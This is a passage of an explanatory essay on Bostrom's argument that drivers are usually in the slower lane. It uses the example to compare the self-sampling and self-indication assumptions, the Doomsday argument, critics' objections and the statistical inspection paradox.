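Professor Polus, a traffic engineer, was more pessimistic about that. He told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2005) that on highways lane changing is "greatly detrimental to the flow", although overtaking helps on two-lane roads by breaking up convoys behind slow vehicles. *The Science Of Traffic* (Steins, 2005) quotes his explanation that drivers brake when a car pulls in and take time to regain speed. This opens uneven gaps, which tempt more drivers to switch. Polus calculated that the resulting stop-and-go waves cut the number of cars in a stretch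 of road by about 10%. That is a fall in density, which lowers flow only if speed does not rise enough to compensate.

### The safety argument and Redelmeier's concession

Redelmeier and Tibshirani gave their advice for safety reasons. They used an Ontario government report to suggest that driving is roughly three times as risky during a lane change, assuming that lane changes take up less than 1% of driving time, a share they admitted nobody knew precisely. They also said that inappropriate lane changes caused about 300,000 collisions a year in the United States.

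Bostrom did not dispute these figures. In the preprint and again in the book, he rejects the advice outright, but in the *Plus* essay he says only that there is no case for fewer lane changes "in order to speed up overall traffic flow". Redelmeier and Tibshirani gave the advice for safety reasons. The essay's claim does not address their argument, which Bostrom would have to answer to reject the advice outright.

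The Japanese data give the safety argument some more support. Hou and colleagues measured how much of the time following cars were dangerously close to a collision, judged by how soon they would hit the car ahead if neither changed speed. This measure, combined for the two lanes, rose by 6.6% after a lane change, with a confidence interval of 1.7% to 11.9%. They caution that this is not the same as a rise in the probability of a crash.

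Redelmeier's concession appears in *The Physics of . . . Changing Lanes*, which seems to be the online title of *Stay Patient, Stay Alive* (Discover, April 2005). The reporter writes that Redelmeier "concedes Bostrom's point" but does not quote him doing so. Redelmeier may have accepted only that more drivers are in slow lanes, or also that changing lanes often saves time. In defending his advice, he called the benefits "sometimes illusory".

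The word "sometimes" leaves room for Bostrom's argument because it allows that the next lane may really be faster. Later summaries did not always include the word. When the website KDnuggets reproduced the opening of *Think the Answer's Clear?* (Hafner, 2010), a New York Times profile of Redelmeier, the introduction listed among his findings that the benefits of changing lanes "are illusory". According to the Discover article, Bostrom advised drivers to change lanes more often if they can do so safely.

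## What the example teaches about reasoning as a random observer

If a researcher picks a driver at random, the probability that the driver is in the slow lane equals that lane's share of drivers. A driver wondering why his own lane is slow has not been picked at random, so he needs some other reason to treat that share as his own probability of being in the slow lane.

Bostrom's answer is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which the driver reasons as if he were a random sample from his reference class, the group of observers he counts himself among. Here that group could be the drivers on the road. He then takes the fraction of the group in a given lane as the probability that he is in that lane, without assuming that anyone was actually picked at random.

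In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom defends the rule with a dungeon of 100 cells. Each cell holds one prisoner, and the prisoners know that 90 cells are blue on the outside and 10 are red. A prisoner who knows nothing else should be 90% confident that his cell is blue. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90% of them win, but if they decide by coin toss, only about half do.

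Bostrom admits that counting winners does not settle how confident each prisoner should be. Everyone could win by betting from a list that matched each name to the right colour, but no prisoner could tell that list from the wrong ones. He adds that if all the prisoners have the same confidence and bet accordingly, 90% is the only level at which a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from them as a group. How they reached their cells does not matter, as long as they know nothing about it that hints at the colour.

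Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, describes a driver in the same position. The driver enters a dark tunnel that automatically shunts the car into one of two lanes, and hears on the radio that there are 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. The driver should think there is a 1% chance of being in the left lane.

### Why Bostrom moves from drivers to moments

In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, Bostrom first applies SSA to how drivers spend their time. If the average driver spends most of their time in slow lanes, you probably do too, but you could still be in a fast lane now.

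Bostrom makes this step more rigorous with the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA). *Observation Selection Theory* defines it as the same rule applied to observer-moments, or brief stretches of an observer's time. You treat your present moment as a random sample from all the moments that drivers spend on the road. If most of those moments are in slow lanes, your present one probably is too.

The two rules can give different answers. In the earlier congested example, both lanes carry the same number of cars an hour. If nobody changes lanes, half of the day's drivers use the slow lane, so SSA applied to all of them gives a driver an even chance of being in it. SSSA gives two thirds, because drivers as a group spend two thirds of their time on the road in the slow lane. A driver could get the same figure from SSA by looking at the clock and counting only the drivers on that stretch at that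 time.

Bostrom also imagines Mr. Amnesiac, the only person who ever exists, who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. He cannot remember how long he has been anywhere, so he should be two-thirds confident that he is in the first room. He cannot get this answer from SSA because there is only one observer to sample. He can get it by sampling observer-moments, which can be any length as long as they are all equal and short enough for the problem.

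### Why the traffic case is easy

It hardly matters how broadly a driver defines the reference class. Even if it includes pedestrians, or everyone on Earth, he can disregard anyone who isn't driving on this road, because he knows that he is. That still leaves two drivers in the slow lane for every one in the fast lane.

In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, Bostrom explains that the argument fails if moments in the fast lane are so much more likely to belong to one's reference class that they outweigh the larger number of moments in the slow lane. This would happen, for example, if drivers in slow lanes became so bored that their brains stopped working. Bostrom calls the traffic result "very firm" because it holds for almost any reasonable reference class.

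The number of observers is also fixed. In the congested example, each kilometre has 75 drivers whether you are one of the 50 in the slow lane or one of the 25 in the fast lane. Under the rival self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Here it favours neither possibility, so SIA gives the same answer as SSA. In the tunnel, Armstrong gets 1% from both rules.

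The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) disagree when Bostrom changes the example. A creator tosses a fair coin, then makes one person in a tunnel if it lands heads or 99 people if it lands tails. You wake up in the tunnel. SIA gives heads a probability of 1%, because tails produces 99 times as many people. SSA gives 50% if nobody else exists, because everyone is in the tunnel either way. But if ten people outside the tunnel also belong to your reference class, SSA gives about 9%, and this falls towards 1% as the number of outsiders grows. SSA's answer now depends largely on the choice of reference class, which made no difference in the traffic example.

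### From lanes to planets

Bostrom uses traffic to introduce harder problems. In the *Plus* essay, Bostrom goes from the lanes to the evolution of intelligent life, and then to multiverse theories, which hold that our universe is one of a vast number. In *Anthropic Bias*, traffic is one of five scientific uses of SSA:

- getting testable predictions from theories of a very large universe
- assessing Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of why entropy, a measure of disorder, increases over time
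- reasoning about how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve
- explaining why the next lane seems faster
- possibly testing whether all the outcomes allowed by quantum physics really happen, or only one of them.

The first use shows why Bostrom thinks science needs such a rule. Astronomers measure the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, a few observers would get this reading through illusions or freak local conditions even if the true value were 3.1. Since someone would measure 2.7 either way, the evidence against 3.1 is that *we* measured it, which would be very unlikely if we were random observers and the true value were 3.1. The traffic argument relies on the same inference from what most observers see to what you should expect to see.

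The case of intelligent life differs from traffic because a planet without intelligent life has no one to observe it, whereas a driver exists in either lane and can compare the two. Only the planet case fits the definition in *Observation Selection Effect*, by steven0461 and Sotala, under which an observation selection effect occurs when some property is correlated with the observer existing.

Suppose there are a billion Earth-like planets. On one hypothesis intelligent life evolves on half of them, and on another it evolves on only one in a million, or about 1,000 planets. Either way, observers almost certainly exist, so under SSA the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth favours neither hypothesis.

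*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the introduction to Bostrom's book, notes an exception. Our existence is evidence against any hypothesis that makes it unlikely that intelligent life evolved anywhere. For example, if there were a billion planets and intelligent life had a one in a trillion chance of evolving on each, the chance that it evolved on any of them would be only about one in 1,000.

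SIA gives a different answer. If inhabited planets have similar populations, the first hypothesis implies about 500,000 times as many observers as the second, so SIA favours it by that factor. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's argument about traffic but reject his argument about planets.

### When the number of people is unknown

Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, and you learn that you were the 60th person born. Under SSA, your chance of being 60th is one in 100 if the total is 100, and one in 10,000 if it is 10,000. Being 60th is therefore 100 times as likely if the total is 100, so the odds shift from even to 100 to 1 in favor of the smaller total, a probability of about 99%.

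Under SIA, you first update on the fact that you exist, which favours the larger total by 100 to 1 because it has 100 times as many people. Learning that you are number 60 then favours the smaller total by the same factor. The two updates cancel out, leaving each total at 50%.

The SSA calculation is a small version of the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity is likely to die out sooner than people would otherwise expect. SIA avoids this conclusion but has its own awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before the physicists can run an experiment to test them, the philosopher announces that the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true.

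Bostrom rejects SIA, but he also wants to avoid SSA's more counterintuitive results. In *Observation Selection Theory*, he notes that the paradoxes arise when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. He proposes that a person's reference class may change as they learn more. If someone who knows they are number 60 includes only moments with that same knowledge in their reference class, the observation is certain under both totals, and the odds stay even. He concludes that the Doomsday argument is inconclusive.

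Armstrong argues that SSA and SIA answer different questions. SSA averages the proportions found within each possible world, while SIA counts possible observers across all of them. In traffic, both questions have the same answer, so the example gives no reason to prefer either rule.

### Two rooms and a coin

In 2004, Stathis Papaioannou raised an objection on the Everything mailing list, a forum for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. In his example, you stand before two doors. One leads to a room of 1,000 people and the other to a room of ten, but you don't know which is which. You toss a coin to choose a door and walk into the dark. The coin gives you an even chance of being in either room, but by analogy with the traffic argument, you would conclude that you are almost certainly in the crowded one.

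In *RE: Observation selection effects*, Finney (2004) replied that you are typical of the people in the room only if you chose it the same way the others did. He changed the example so that your coin lands on one side 99% of the time, but you don't know which. If all 1,010 people used coins with the same bias, about 1,000 of them would end up in one room, and you would have good reason to expect to be there too.

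Papaioannou's example shows that headcounts are a poor guide for someone who knows they chose differently from everyone else. Finney thought this was a problem for the traffic argument too, since drivers choose lanes from long experience and differ widely in age and personality. A driver with a good record of finding the fast lane should trust that record more than the headcount. Papaioannou's example does not refute SSA as Bostrom states it, however, because the coin is evidence about how you reached the room.

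However, a driver who tossed a coin to choose her lane for each kilometre would still spend more of her time in the slow lane, like Bernhardsson's supermarket shopper. The coin toss therefore does not give her an even chance of being in either lane at every moment. In Papaioannou's example, by contrast, nothing makes people stay longer in the crowded room.

Papaioannou also proposed a game called Flip-Flop. An odd number of players, say 101, each pay $1 and toss a coin in private. The side that comes up less often wins. Before learning which side won, each player can keep their result or switch to the opposite one. Those who end up on the winning side receive $2. Papaioannou thought that a typical player should break even either way, since heads and tails are equally likely to win. Yet if everyone switched, the players as a group would come out ahead.

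Mikes (2004) replied that a player who gets heads has a slight reason to think that most others did too, but he doubted that anyone could calculate the effect. The calculation is simple. In about 8% of games, the other 100 players split evenly between heads and tails, so your own toss puts you in the majority. In the rest, you are equally likely to be in the majority or the minority. You are therefore in the majority about 54% of the time, and switching earns you about 8 cents a game on average.

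In a message that Mayes (2004) forwarded, Jesse Mazer compared the game to Newcomb's paradox, because the right choice might depend on whether you treat your decision as independent of everyone else's. But the organisers count the original tosses, so it does not matter whether other players switch.

The 54% is also the average share of players in the majority. Treating yourself as a random player gives the right answer here because everyone tossed the same kind of coin, which is a condition Finney's reply requires.

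### What a driver can see

Bostrom claims only that SSA gives a "prior probability", which applies before drivers look at the next lane. Real drivers can usually see it. Suppose a driver starts with a two-thirds chance that the next lane is faster, and that a glance correctly identifies the faster lane nine times in ten. If the next lane looks faster, the chance rises to about 95%. If it looks slower, the chance falls to about 18%.

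The number of drivers in each lane therefore matters less as the driver's view improves. It can still help explain why drivers are so often in the slower lane over many trips, which is the question Bostrom set out to answer.

### Whether the example supports SSA

The LessWrong writer dadadarren argues that the traffic case is not really an anthropic problem, meaning one that needs a special theory of observers. Ordinary causes can explain it, such as drivers crowding into a lane that looks attractive and slowing it down. Dadadarren accepts that a driver is more likely to be in the slow lane, because all drivers go through the same process of ending up in a lane. The reasoning would be the same if the other drivers were pigs. Dadadarren objects to treating "I" as a random sample of observers when no such process took place.

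Two examples with numbered rooms show the distinction. In *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?*, someone puts a hundred people to sleep and moves each to a random room. Each person has a 1% chance of waking in room 1 and could check this by repeating the experiment many times. In the other example, a machine creates one person in each room, and on dadadarren's view, the probability that "I" am in a particular room is undefined.

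A commenter on *an intro to anthropic reasoning using the boy or girl* objects that this depends heavily on what "randomly" means. The objection is strong because people waking in the two examples could have the same information about where they are, and the same bets would do equally well in both. Bostrom's prisoners should likewise be 90% confident of being in a blue cell even if they have been there since birth.

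Whichever view is right about the created people, the traffic arithmetic is an example of the inspection paradox from ordinary statistics. A person picked at random is more likely to come from a large group than a small one, and a moment picked at random is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. If a college has one class of 90 students and one of ten, the average class has 50 students. But averaged over students, the class size is 82, because 90 of the 100 students are in the large class. Slow lanes are like the large class because they hold more of the drivers.

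*The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* criticises Bostrom's method more generally for failing to connect with standard selection effects in statistics. The connection is easy to make in traffic, because a driver could record which lane was faster at random moments over a year and use the results to estimate the chance that the next lane is faster at a typical moment, without invoking SSA.

To draw a conclusion about his own situation from the inspection paradox, a driver still has to apply the share of drivers, or of driving time, to himself. He can do this with a much weaker principle, that of giving equal probability to possibilities when he has no reason to prefer any of them. Bostrom acknowledges that this principle also works in the dungeon, though he argues that it fails in harder cases.

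Bostrom's own test for an observation selection effect also casts doubt on whether the traffic example is one. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, he retells Francis Bacon's story of a man who sees a temple painting of people who made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. The man asks where the pictures are of those who made vows and drowned. Bostrom says this is not an observation selection effect, because explaining it does not seem to require a theory of such effects. Explaining the traffic example may not require one either.

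Traffic therefore illustrates SSA well but gives little reason to prefer it to SIA, the weaker principle or dadadarren's view, because they all give the same answer here. Bostrom also defends SSA with other cases, and he challenges critics to find a simpler or more plausible rule that works in all his thought experiments and scientific applications. Stronger support for SSA would have to come from cases such as cosmology, where nobody assigns observers to their places or can repeat the experiment.
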